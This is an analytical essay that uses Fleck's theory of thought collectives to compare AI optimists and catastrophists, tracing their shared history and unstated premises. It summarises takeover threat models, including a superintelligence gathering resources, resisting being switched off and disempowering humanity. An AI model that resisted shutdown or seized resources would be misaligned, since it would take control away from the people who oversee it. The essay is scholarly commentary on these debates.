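# The tacit assumptions shared by AI optimists and AI catastrophists

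## The two camps and Fleck's theory of thought collectives

Many people who build or write about artificial intelligence expect machines that will think far better than any human, but they disagree about what will happen next. In this report, *optimists* are people who expect such AI and want it sooner. They expect it to bring cures, abundance and eventually a civilization that spreads to the stars. *Catastrophists* also expect such AI, but think it is likely to kill humanity or permanently disempower it, leaving people alive with no say over their future. Many informed people belong to neither camp because they doubt that such AI is coming.

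Both camps talk about *superintelligence*, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition varies a little. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for anything from a system that surpasses the brightest minds in every domain to one that surpasses all of humanity combined. It distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could automate most of the tasks people now do. *Alignment* is the work of getting an AI to pursue what people want from it, rather than something that only looked like it during training. The camps disagree mostly about whether anyone will achieve alignment before superintelligence arrives, and whether it would matter if nobody did.

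AI optimists and AI catastrophists may have much in common, though their loud dispute makes this easy to miss. In the 1930s the microbiologist Ludwik Fleck developed a theory of how people who talk to one another come to see things alike without noticing it. Fleck had bacteriologists in mind, but the theory is general enough to try applying to this dispute.

### The founding texts

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is the optimists' most doctrinaire wing. Its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon (who posted as "Beff Jezos") and the pseudonymous bayeslord, set out its creed as a list of short points in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They begin with thermodynamics, from which they conclude that the universe tends towards greater intelligence. They count capitalism as a form of intelligence too, one that no regulator understands well enough to steer, so they want to let it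 run and help it run faster. They profess no special loyalty to biological life. To "AGI alarmists" they reply that higher intelligence will win out because it is better at finding and using resources, and that unconscious "zombie" minds would lose to conscious ones. The first reply is an odd reassurance, since a catastrophist could fully agree with it, and they give only one line of support for the second.

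The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought a friendlier version to a much larger public. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) calls AI a "universal problem solver", calls deaths that faster AI development would have prevented "a form of murder", and lists "existential risk" first among the names of a sixty-year campaign to demoralize society. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first in its list of patron saints, and Fortune (2023) described the text as an effective-accelerationist manifesto. But Andreessen insists that the machines work for us and that people will always be technology's masters, whereas Verdon and bayeslord look forward to intelligence leaving the human form behind. Andreessen also writes as much about machines that augment people as about machines that outgrow them, so he is less central to the optimist camp than his tone suggests.

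On the other side, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the catastrophists their first full-length argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that machines with very different goals would have the same reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. A machine that passed human ability might improve itself quickly, gain a decisive lead over everyone, and use it for something no human would want. Bostrom also thought the possible benefits were enormous, but he urged people to solve the problem of control before anyone builds such a machine.

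In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They say that developers grow modern AI systems by training rather than design them, so nobody chooses what goals a system ends up with. If such a system were scaled up to superintelligence, they argue, it would have both a reason to take the planet's resources and the means to do so. They ask governments to halt development worldwide. Amadori and colleagues call the camp's position the "extinction doctrine" and describe versions that range from a sudden takeover by one machine to a gradual loss of control, in which AI replaces people job by job and office by office until they control nothing.

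### The camps in late 2026

The line between the camps has become harder to draw. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to slow its most advanced work. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reported it the same day. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could potentially seize control of the whole internet, and he proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, shared safety standards and coordination between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. All three run companies that are racing to build the technology they want slowed. Two days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, took a call from President Trump on speaker while on stage in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience that robots would not take over the world and that the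 alarm was a hoax, and Huang promised that no slowdown would happen.

These details come from Huxiu's *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (roughly, "An 'AI doomsday' play for five men"), a Chinese opinion piece from 2026. Its writer thinks none of the five meant what they said: Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, OpenAI was losing money, Musk was behind his competitors, Huang had chips to sell and Trump had an election coming. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, is equally suspicious of the critics of AI warnings. Johnston says that industry insiders and political groups are spreading the backlash, but concedes that the people who give the warnings are well funded too. Some of this is probably right, but motives matter less here than they might seem to, because even someone who talks up doomsday to sell shares has to reason from premises that their audience finds obvious.

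Trump wants speed but, judging by the call, doesn't expect anything like superintelligence, which puts him outside the optimist camp as defined above. Amodei expects superintelligence soon and is building towards it, but wants it to arrive later than it otherwise would. Some accelerationists also accept delay. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) defends a slower pace under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The most extreme positions have changed little. Yudkowsky and Soares still want a halt, and Verdon's followers still want full speed.

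### How talk turns into a thought style

Ludwik Fleck (1896–1961) was a Polish-Jewish microbiologist who ran diagnostic laboratories in Lwów. He failed to get the academic post he wanted, and in 1935 he published *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact*. He survived Auschwitz and Buchenwald, where he worked on a team of prisoners that made typhus vaccine for the German army. Löwy (2016) recounts in *Fleck the Public Health Expert* that the team sabotaged the vaccine. After the war Fleck became a professor in Lublin, and he died in Israel.

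Fleck denied that anyone learns about the world alone. A layman asked to describe a laboratory experiment will dwell on trivia and miss what a scientist would think important. Fleck suggested that an honest report would be "I have a chaos". People must learn what to look for before they can see anything definite, and they learn it from other people. A *thought collective* is any set of people who keep exchanging ideas, and it may last as long as one conversation or as long as a church. The exchange produces a *thought style*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck* defines as a readiness to perceive in a certain direction, together with the problems a collective finds interesting, the judgments it considers evident and the methods it uses.

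Löwy gives an example from Fleck's own field, medicine, in which a bacteriologist, a dermatologist and a psychiatrist look at the same patient. The dermatologist sees changes in the skin that the bacteriologist misses, the bacteriologist would recognize microbes in the blood that mean nothing to the dermatologist, and both miss a change of mood that is obvious to the psychiatrist. Fleck thought that learning to see one kind of pattern often makes a person lose the ability to see another, so more training would not simply add the missing skills.

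A thought style develops without anyone designing it. A new line of research usually starts from what Fleck called a *proto-idea*, a vague notion that may be centuries old, such as the ancient guess that matter consists of atoms. Each person who takes it up understands it a little differently, because each has different reading and experience, and passes on a changed version. After enough of these small misunderstandings, the words mean something new, and practically nothing remains of what the first speaker intended. Fleck argued that by then the thought belongs to the collective. Agreement comes late in the process, when nobody can say any longer who started it.

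A collective that lasts divides into an inner, *esoteric* circle of specialists and an outer, *exoteric* circle of people who trust them. Ideas change as they pass between the two. A bacteriologist writing to a colleague about a throat swab describes the rods in detail and calls diphtheria probable, but tells the family doctor that the culture produced typical diphtheria bacilli. Popular books go further and omit the doubts, and since future specialists first meet their subject in these books, they begin their training with the simplified version. When laymen repeat what the experts told them, the experts in turn take it as public confirmation that they were right.

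What holds all these people together is a *collective mood*. Members feel like comrades and look on outsiders with contempt or worse. Their technical terms acquire what Fleck called a "thought-charm", so that a word works as a slogan as well as a name. Mood also decides where the effort goes. Fleck put the success of syphilis research down to the shame attached to the disease, which created public pressure for a cure, and thought tuberculosis had lagged because people found it romantic. (The encyclopedia calls this claim controversial, and it does look hard to test.)

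### What a collective chooses and what it then finds

Fleck divided every piece of knowledge into *active* and *passive* elements. A thought collective brings the active elements to its inquiry, and the passive ones then follow whether or not anyone likes them.

*Ludwik Fleck's 'active' and 'passive' elements of knowledge revisited* (Binney, 2016) illustrates the distinction with atomic weights. Chemists of the early twentieth century could not weigh a single atom, but they could compare atoms by weighing equal volumes of different gases. To turn these comparisons into numbers, they had to fix one weight by convention, and they set oxygen at exactly 16. Hydrogen then had to be 1.008. If they had set oxygen at 100, hydrogen would have been 6.3. The chemists' choice of 16 is the active element, and the passive element is the ratio between the two weights, which stays at about 15.87 to 1 whatever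 number they choose.

Few cases are this clear. Chemists knew that the 16 was a convention, but researchers usually don't know that they have adopted an active element, and if asked why they believed it, they would answer, in Fleck's words, "Because it is true". The distinction has also confused good readers. Thomas Kuhn, whose theory of scientific revolutions owes something to Fleck, found it unenlightening, and Binney counts three rival interpretations, one of which makes Fleck an extreme relativist. On Binney's reading, which is the most usable, active elements are necessary for a finding but do not determine what it will be. The chemists had to pick a standard before they could weigh hydrogen, but they still had to weigh it to get the result.

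### Syphilis, mercury and a blood test

Fleck's main case was syphilis. Early modern physicians regarded all venereal disease as a single illness, the "carnal scourge", which included what doctors now call gonorrhoea and soft chancre. They gave patients mercury and found that it sometimes worked and sometimes made matters worse. Another definition identified syphilis as the disease that mercury cures.

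Suppose a patient with gonorrhoea takes mercury and does not improve. A physician who believes in the carnal scourge concludes that mercury sometimes fails against syphilis. A physician who defines syphilis by its cure concludes that this patient never had it. Both have seen the same result, and repeating the trial would not bring them closer to agreement, because each reasons correctly from a different starting point. No patient could ever show the second physician that mercury fails to cure syphilis, because he would conclude that anyone it failed to cure never had the disease.

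The history was less clear-cut than this contrast suggests. Binney notes in a footnote that physicians applied the mercury definition only once the disease had spread through the body, and still thought of the early, genital stage as the carnal scourge. The two physicians therefore illustrate the logic but don't represent rival schools. Binney found a real case of the trap in a 1998 study by Ewing-Cobbs and colleagues of head injuries in forty young children. To sort the children into abused and not abused, the researchers presumed assault where a child had certain kinds of bleeding in the skull and eyes and the family reported nothing worse than a short fall. They then compared the two groups and reported that this bleeding, in the absence of a serious accident, was a sign of abuse, which they had already assumed when sorting the children.

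The blood test for syphilis also shows how the results of a thought style can turn against it. The proto-idea behind the test was the centuries-old belief that syphilis fouls the blood. By 1906 August von Wassermann and his team in Berlin had a modern version of it, that each disease has its own microbe and the body responds to each microbe with antibodies that fit nothing else. Their test relied on complement, a component of blood serum that gets used up when antibodies bind to their target. The team mixed tissue extracts with serum expected to contain antibodies to the syphilis microbe, then added red blood cells and antibodies against those cells. Any complement left over would make the cells burst. If the cells stayed whole, the complement had already been used up, and the team took this to mean that the syphilis antibodies had bound to material from the microbe.

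Wassermann and his colleagues reported positive results from 64 of 69 extracts of syphilitic tissue and from none of 14 controls. The results looked superb, but other workers soon found that extracts from healthy people, which contained no syphilis microbe, reacted as well. After that, nobody could interpret the 64 positives as 64 detections of the microbe. Later serologists, who no longer trusted the same controls, thought the 1906 results that Wassermann had taken as proof came from an experiment gone wrong.

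Researchers altered the procedure and began looking for antibodies in patients' blood, and the test then identified people with syphilis well enough for doctors to rely on it. Fleck concluded that Wassermann's team had reached a sound result from mistaken premises. He also thought they could not have reached it without premises of some kind, since nobody would have built the test unless they believed in specific antibodies.

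Van den Belt (2011), in *The Collective Construction of a Scientific Fact*, re-examined the early years of the reaction, noted that Fleck had worked from a limited set of documents, and found several problems with his account. These problems weaken Fleck's history of the episode more than his point about definitions, which readers can check using the example of the two physicians and the dose of mercury.

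### Why members hardly ever notice their own style

Wassermann himself is the best example. Fleck compared the papers from the time of the discovery with what Wassermann wrote about fifteen years later, and found that Wassermann remembered a wandering search full of lucky errors as direct progress toward a goal. As far as Fleck could tell, Wassermann had honestly forgotten that he ever thought differently.

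Fleck held that an individual is "never, or hardly ever" conscious of the prevailing thought style, and gave several reasons. The style is built into the meanings of words, so anyone who objects to it seems not to understand the words. It is also built into the instruments. Facts that don't fit it get little attention. Physicists knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's mechanics, but they did not publicize this until Einstein's theory explained it. *Scientific fact and objectivity* (2018), a teaching handout, gives a simpler explanation. It points out that English speakers know they speak English because they have met people who don't, whereas researchers have nothing comparable to contrast with their thought style, because the alternatives all look false or absurd.

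When members of different collectives do meet, each sees the passive side of their own knowledge, which feels like plain reality, but only the active side of the other's, which looks made up. An alien style of thought therefore looks "like a free flight of fancy", and the person who holds it seems foolish.

Fleck's view of truth gives a reason to doubt that optimists and catastrophists are two thought collectives with two styles, even though the way they talk about each other suggests it. He denied that the same thought could be true for one collective and false for another. He argued that a statement is either true for everyone who shares a style or false for all of them, and that people with different styles are not dealing with the same statement. On this account, people need a good deal of common ground to contradict each other properly. Lavoisier listed heat among the chemical elements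 and Boltzmann later took it to be the motion of atoms, but they were not contradicting each other, because they were talking about different things.

Andreessen writes that people's fears are unwarranted, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone will die. They seem to understand each other well, which is why they are so angry. They may be mistaken, since Fleck also thought that people misread strangers without knowing it. But if they do understand each other, then two groups can disagree bitterly about where superintelligence leads while agreeing, without having discussed it, on what intelligence is, how it grows and what it would do with the world. Can such opponents share one thought style?

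## Whether the two camps belong to one thought collective

For Fleck, a shared thought style comes from long exchange, with common training, words and mood. It therefore matters how much optimists and catastrophists have talked to each other. If they reasoned alike without much contact, Fleck's theory would not explain the similarity, and we would have to suspect that they had simply looked at the same facts.

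### The Extropians

Much of the early discussion took place in the 1990s on the Extropians mailing list. The Extropians were *transhumanists*, people who want to use technology to exceed the limits of human biology, and most were libertarians. They discussed uploading minds into computers and settling space. Nick Bostrom and a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote to the list.

In *Sites* (1996), Yudkowsky announced two new web pages to the other members and offered them an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The *singularity* is the moment when minds smarter than ours take over from people in driving progress and people can no longer forecast the future. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularized the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty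 years and the human era to end soon after. He also asked whether anyone could guide events so that humanity survived. The young Yudkowsky adopted Vinge's forecast but did not take up his question. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post to the list, he described borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity. The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000 with the aim of speeding up AI. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares call for a halt to AI development.

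Yudkowsky described part of this turn himself in a 2008 essay, *Raised in Technophilia*. He recalls a childhood in which engineers were the good guys and regulators the bad ones. In about 1997 he noticed that molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, might wipe out intelligent life on Earth. He concluded that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology did, so the right course was "full steam ahead on AI", which he had wanted anyway. He writes of his old plans that "my mind found reasons to keep them". Fleck found that Wassermann had tidied up the account of his own past, so a memoir written ten years later needs checking. The 1996 post supports at least the early enthusiasm.

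Some years later Yudkowsky decided that nobody knew how to give a superintelligence the right goals, and turned against building one. He still wanted what it could do. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* (2025), he told the journalist Sigal Samuel that "there's literally nothing else our species can bet on" for colonizing the galaxies. Yudkowsky's website still lists an essay called "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism".

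The optimists descend less clearly from the Extropians. Giulio Prisco, a veteran of the mailing lists, writes in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that the new movement is really about everything they used to discuss there. Verdon named his company Extropic, and in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of an online conversation, he admits to an early "posthumanist/transhumanist bent". The programmer George Hotz provides a small but better piece of evidence. In July 2023 he listed Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001) among five links that had shaped how he thinks, and the next month he argued against Yudkowsky in a public debate.

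### How warnings became companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI link the two camps more closely than the mailing list does. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that the catastrophists helped create these companies by persuading everyone that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful. Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met a founder of DeepMind at one of the institute's events and became DeepMind's first investor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, which Landau-Taylor describes as a vehicle for Yudkowsky's views, and months later they helped found OpenAI.

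Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, also joined. From 2015 they invited the heads of AI labs to their conferences to speak and recruit, and in 2017 their largest funder, Open Philanthropy, directed $30 million to OpenAI. When Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic, they cited ideas about alignment from these circles.

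Landau-Taylor writes as an opponent and sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, but others confirm the main connection. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also traces Altman's inspiration to the "doomer" canon. It is harder to accept Landau-Taylor's suggestion that nobody has accelerated AI more than the people who warn against it. Google and Facebook were hiring neural-network researchers by 2013 for ordinary commercial reasons, and somebody would probably have built large language models without Yudkowsky. Still, the founders of these particular labs learned to think about AI partly from people who feared it.

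The warning changed as it passed to the founders, much as Fleck would have predicted. The original warning was that superintelligence was possible, nearly all-powerful and hostile by default. The founders kept the first two claims, treated the third as an engineering problem and raised money. Some of the people who gave the warning foresaw this response. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement whether their campaign might inspire others to speed up the research. By his account, both found this entirely plausible, but neither seemed very interested.

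Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of the AI safety community in 2024. They examined four ways its members produce knowledge and recruit others: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups of effective altruists, people who study extinction risk and others had merged into one "epistemic community", with its own values and methods of producing knowledge. Its members carry its ideas into the technology companies, universities and policy organizations where they work. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading papers on web forums about how to make them safer.

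That student has had the training and sustained exchange that Fleck looked for, and works both to speed AI up and to make it safe. But Ahmed and colleagues interpreted a community's practices and did not count who talks to whom. They also chose to say little about neighbouring groups. Their study is good evidence for a thought collective that includes both catastrophists and people in the labs, but it provides almost no evidence about Verdon or Andreessen.

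### The TESCREAL thesis

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who used to belong to one of the movements, go much further. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want to spread through space and redesign galaxies, Rationalists belong to the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve human reasoning, and longtermists think our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their 2024 paper from Gebru's institute, DAIR, they argue that the moral framework behind the race to AGI grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' racism and ableism remain widespread among the people running the race. They don't claim that everyone involved holds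 all these beliefs. The educational site Globaia notes in its summary that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies.

Torres had already applied the idea to the two camps in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written after OpenAI's board fired and rehired Altman in November 2023. Torres writes that on a five-foot-square map of ideologies, accelerationism and effective altruism would be about an inch apart, and both would be about three feet from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers. Torres calls the quarrel a "family dispute". Both sides want a vast civilization that spreads through space and keeps the "light of consciousness" burning.

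Some members of the two camps agree with Torres that they share common ground. Verdon has said that effective altruism and e/acc "align on quite a few things". When someone asked online for a name for people who are e/acc about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered that the name was "doomer". These remarks support Torres's view, but they count against the idea that the common ground goes unnoticed, at least when it comes to the camps' hopes for the future.

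How similar the two camps look depends on what is compared. Torres compared their visions of the far future, which are similar, but a government deciding whether to permit the next big training run would find the camps opposed. Torres also has to stretch some terms to group them together. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among his enemies, and Torres replies that Andreessen is no less worried about existential risks than the longtermists, since for him the risk is people who slow AI down. By that standard, almost anyone with a strong opinion about the future worries about existential risk.

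In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen could not have their argument without common assumptions, such as that human minds are not special and that the future will soon get very strange. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would likewise notice mainly that both believe in elections. People easily miss what is controversial in their perspective when they mostly talk to others who share it. But Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can fear advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or fill the galaxy.

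Gebru and Torres trace the movement to build AGI back to eugenics. Critics object that this infers guilt from ancestry, and they would be right if ancestry were the only argument. The old belief that syphilis fouls the blood had a worse pedigree than transhumanism, yet it led to a useful blood test. But Gebru and Torres also claim that discriminatory attitudes are still common in the movement. Neither the movement's ancestry nor the objection to arguing from it can settle that claim, which would require a study of the attitudes of the people concerned. The findings would be of little help in judging whether intelligence can improve itself or whether a superintelligence would seize resources.

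### Rival accounts of what the camps share

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (2024), the historian Thomas Moynihan traces the two camps back even further and draws a milder conclusion. He finds that both expect a historic threshold, perhaps an imminent one, beyond which everything recognizably human may dissolve. Christians had disagreed over something similar. Gregory of Nyssa warned in the fourth century against "arriving too quickly at the limit of perfection", while the medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit abandoned moral restraint to become godlike sooner.

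Moynihan does not think this refutes anyone. He borrows the philosopher Hans Blumenberg's 1964 reply to Karl Löwith, who had dismissed the modern idea of progress as disguised Christian prophecy. Blumenberg argued that Christianity had taught people to ask what history was for, but the ending it promised never came, so people overstretched the new idea of progress to fill the gap. Moynihan suspects that some talk of AI is overstretched in the same way, especially the hope that an aligned superintelligence would give history a final, perfect state. He still considers the risks very real.

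In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, and that both utopians and dystopians mistakenly treat it as something like a separate species. They disagree with Torres about which shared mistake matters. An optimist could stop hoping for the galaxies and the trillions of digital people, and want AI only to cure cancer, but still picture a superhuman agent finding the cure. That optimist would no longer belong to the family Torres describes, but would still be making the mistake Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

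Metaviews' *The Hidden Ideology of AI* (January 2026) offers another version, in which boosters and doomers both rank minds and tie human worth to cognitive performance. But it wrongly describes the doomers as wanting to preserve a sacred image of human intelligence as unique and irreplaceable, a description that might fit some other critics of AI. Yudkowsky has said nearly the opposite for thirty years, and Brennan lists the ordinariness of human minds among the things Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree on.

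Critics agree that the two camps share something but disagree about what it is. They may also overlook differences between the camps, because critics of AI have a thought collective of their own and both camps are unfamiliar to it. Ahmed published in the same special issue of a journal as Gebru and Torres, and she and Torres both discussed it on Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

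Samuel's evidence avoids this problem because it comes from trying to believe both stories at once. Samuel has philosophical training and could usually hold an argument and its counterargument side by side. Reading Yudkowsky and Soares against people who regard AI as normal technology was more like looking at the drawing that switches between a duck and a rabbit. Fleck would expect this at the border between two thought styles. Samuel reported the switch between the catastrophists and the people who think AI is normal technology, but did not report a similar one between catastrophists and accelerationists.

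### Opposite moods

The case for a single collective is weakest on mood. Members of one collective should feel like comrades, but e/acc began among people who despised the catastrophists. Verdon says that he and his friends met in live audio chats on Twitter, started "ripping on EAs and AI safety", and bonded over it. The investor Joe Lonsdale describes the movement as a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements". Its members call their opponents "decels". *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that Verdon introduced e/acc in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", a very different setting from a research institute in Berkeley.

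The two camps differ in their institutions as well as their jokes. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers who worry about extinction built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. E/acc has a newsletter, many memes and some wealthy supporters. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a discussion on the Rationalist forum LessWrong, thinks the main difference is whether one believes markets will align AI on their own. That is a disagreement about economics and government at least as much as about AI.

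The founders of e/acc knew what they were mocking, but they had learned it from texts and arguments, and then formed a group whose members rewarded one another for rejecting it. Fleck allowed for cases like this. He held that thought styles could be closely or distantly related, as a physicist's is closer to a biologist's than to a mystic's. The history of e/acc fits two collectives with closely related styles better than it fits one divided collective.

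### Who signed what in 2026

In 2026 people from several camps began to publicly support the same demands. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Altman and Musk backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Axios (December 2026) in *AI leaders beg*. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (November 2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists.

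The November statement is probably the worst evidence for a single collective, though it looks like the best. It criticizes Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. A catastrophist can sign because the race may kill everyone, and an accelerationist can sign because the warnings look like a hypocritical way to hold back competitors. Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed the fear of superintelligence altogether, also signed. The signatories formed a tactical alliance, since people can call a company hypocritical without agreeing on whether its warnings or its actions are right.

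The July letter presupposes more agreement. Anyone who wants tools to pace automated AI development must think that AI will do much of the work of developing AI, and that the process might run faster than people can handle. Over a thousand people in rival companies accepted both assumptions. They may have absorbed them from the forums that Ahmed and colleagues studied, or from watching the automation happen at work, and a list of signatures doesn't show which.

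The four men behind the September call run rival companies, but they have argued with one another about superintelligence for about a decade. Musk was an early investor in Hassabis's DeepMind and founded OpenAI with Altman and others, and Amodei worked there before he started Anthropic. Commercial interest may explain why they spoke up in the same month, but they already understood one another's fears. When Amodei proposed legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who is outside this circle, called it "regulatory capture", a term from the ordinary politics of industry and government.

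### Which groups fit

The claim of a single thought collective best fits the safety researchers around Yudkowsky, Bostrom and effective altruism, together with the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and many of their staff. They have read the same books, paid each other's salaries and talked for years, and they use words such as "alignment" and "AGI" without having to define them. Some want to stop AI development and others to continue it, so the group includes both catastrophists and people who are optimists in much of their work. The founders of e/acc are closely related to this group but form their own collective.

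Andreessen fits less well. He has borrowed slogans and patron saints from e/acc, but much of his manifesto expresses an older faith in markets and machines that doesn't depend on superintelligence. Trump and Pinker don't fit at all, and neither do most people who simply like or dislike what AI is doing to their jobs.

Geoffrey Hinton is a difficult case for the view that the two camps belong to one thought collective. He spent decades working on neural networks in universities and at Google, said little about extinction until 2023, and then became one of the most famous catastrophists. If he now holds the same premises as Yudkowsky, he probably did not learn them from the Extropians.

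## How to find a premise that both sides leave unsaid

The history of the two camps can't show that they reason from the same premises, because two groups can read the same books and go to the same parties without believing the same things. We have to look for shared premises in their arguments. Asking people to list their premises is little use, because nobody thinks to mention the most interesting ones. But a careful reader can look for the gap that a missing premise leaves in an argument.

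### The denial test

Suppose someone says that the pub will be open because it is Friday. This doesn't follow unless the pub opens on Fridays, which the speaker didn't say. Logicians call an argument with a missing step an *enthymeme*. Most everyday arguments are enthymemes, since stating every step would be tedious.

More than one sentence will fill the gap. "The pub opens every day" would also work, and a hostile critic can usually find a filler that makes the speaker look foolish. The *denial test* guards against this by checking whether the conclusion loses its support if the filler is false. If the pub closes on Mondays, it may still open on Fridays, so the speaker never needed to believe that it opens every day. The argument does fail if the pub closes on Fridays, so the speaker must be assuming that it opens then.

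Testing an argument by denying a premise shows whether the argument depends on that premise, but not whether the premise is true. A premise counts as shared by optimists and catastrophists only if denying it weakens both of their arguments.

### The two arguments written out

The optimist's argument below combines Andreessen's manifesto with reasoning that *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found among guests on a podcast. Five guests argued that advanced AI could protect humanity from dangers such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change. Italics mark the premises that optimists tend to leave out.

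1. People die of diseases, wars and disasters that better technology could prevent.
2. AI will soon do AI research better than people can.
3. *Each improvement will make the next one easier, so AI will go on to far exceed human intelligence.*
4. *Intelligence is one general ability, and an AI with enough of it can solve almost any problem.*
5. *The AI will have a goal and will use its intelligence to find the means.*
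6. *It will act as a being in its own right, rather than as one more tool of hospitals, companies and governments.*
7. Its goal will be a good one, because people will build it to serve them.
8. *More of a good thing is always better, so there is no point at which to stop.*
9. *Benefits to some people can make up for losses to others, and the benefits of superintelligence will be larger.*
10. So people should build it as soon as they can.

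The catastrophist's argument follows Amadori and colleagues' account of the extinction doctrine. It also resembles the most common pessimistic argument about extinction that Koçak and colleagues found, which twelve guests made.

1. AI will soon do AI research better than people can.
2. *Each improvement will make the next one easier, so AI will go on to far exceed human intelligence.*
3. *Intelligence is one general ability, and an AI with enough of it can overcome almost any opposition.*
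4. *The AI will have a goal and will use its intelligence to find the means.*
5. *It will act as a being in its own right, and people will have to compete with it.*
6. Nobody knows how to make sure that its goal is one that people would want.
7. Almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
8. *It will pursue its goal as far as it can, and won't stop when it has done enough.*
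9. So it will take the energy and materials that people need to live, and nobody will be able to prevent this.
10. *The lives lost, including all those that people would have lived in the future, outweigh anything that people might gain.*
11. So nobody should build it until someone has solved the problem of control.

The stated premises of the two arguments contradict each other only about the AI's goal. Amadori and colleagues found the same split in published writing. They describe writers who expect the first country or company with superintelligence to dominate the world. These writers largely agree with the catastrophists about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but think somebody will learn to control it in time. Amadori and colleagues are on the worried side, so they may be quick to see agreement with their own forecasts.

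Anyone writing out two arguments can word their unstated premises to look alike, so a resemblance between them proves little until the premises have been put to the denial test.

| Premise | What the optimist loses if it is false | What the catastrophist loses if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is one general quantity that confers power | An AI that is brilliant at mathematics might be no help against malaria | An AI that is brilliant at mathematics might be no good at seizing a power station |
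| Intelligence feeds on itself | AI may improve no faster than other technologies, so the great benefits are further off | People have time to notice their mistakes and correct them |
| A mind is a goal plus the means to reach it | There is no reason to expect an AI to direct everything it can do at curing cancer | There is no reason to expect a fixed aim that would make an AI seize resources |
| AI is a separate being | Cures arrive only as fast as hospitals and regulators can test them | The danger comes from people who use AI, and other people can sue them or vote them out |
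| To do well is to maximize | The case for cures survives, but not the case for endless growth | An AI might stop once it had enough, though people could still lose control gradually |
| Value can be added up | It becomes harder to justify risking everyone alive for the sake of larger numbers later | Very little |

The top four premises matter a good deal to both camps. The premise about maximizing matters only to the grander versions of each argument. An optimist who only wants a cure for cancer doesn't need to assume endless growth, and a catastrophist can expect people to hand over control one office at a time without assuming a machine that never stops. The premise about adding up value matters mainly to optimists, because people can object to everyone dying without calculating how much value would be lost. Catastrophists need it only to argue that a small chance of extinction outweighs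 large and likely benefits.

Andreessen would also reject the premise that AI is a separate being, since he insists that the machines work for us. That may be fair, but he would then have to explain why trials, budgets and regulators wouldn't slow this tool down as they do all the others.

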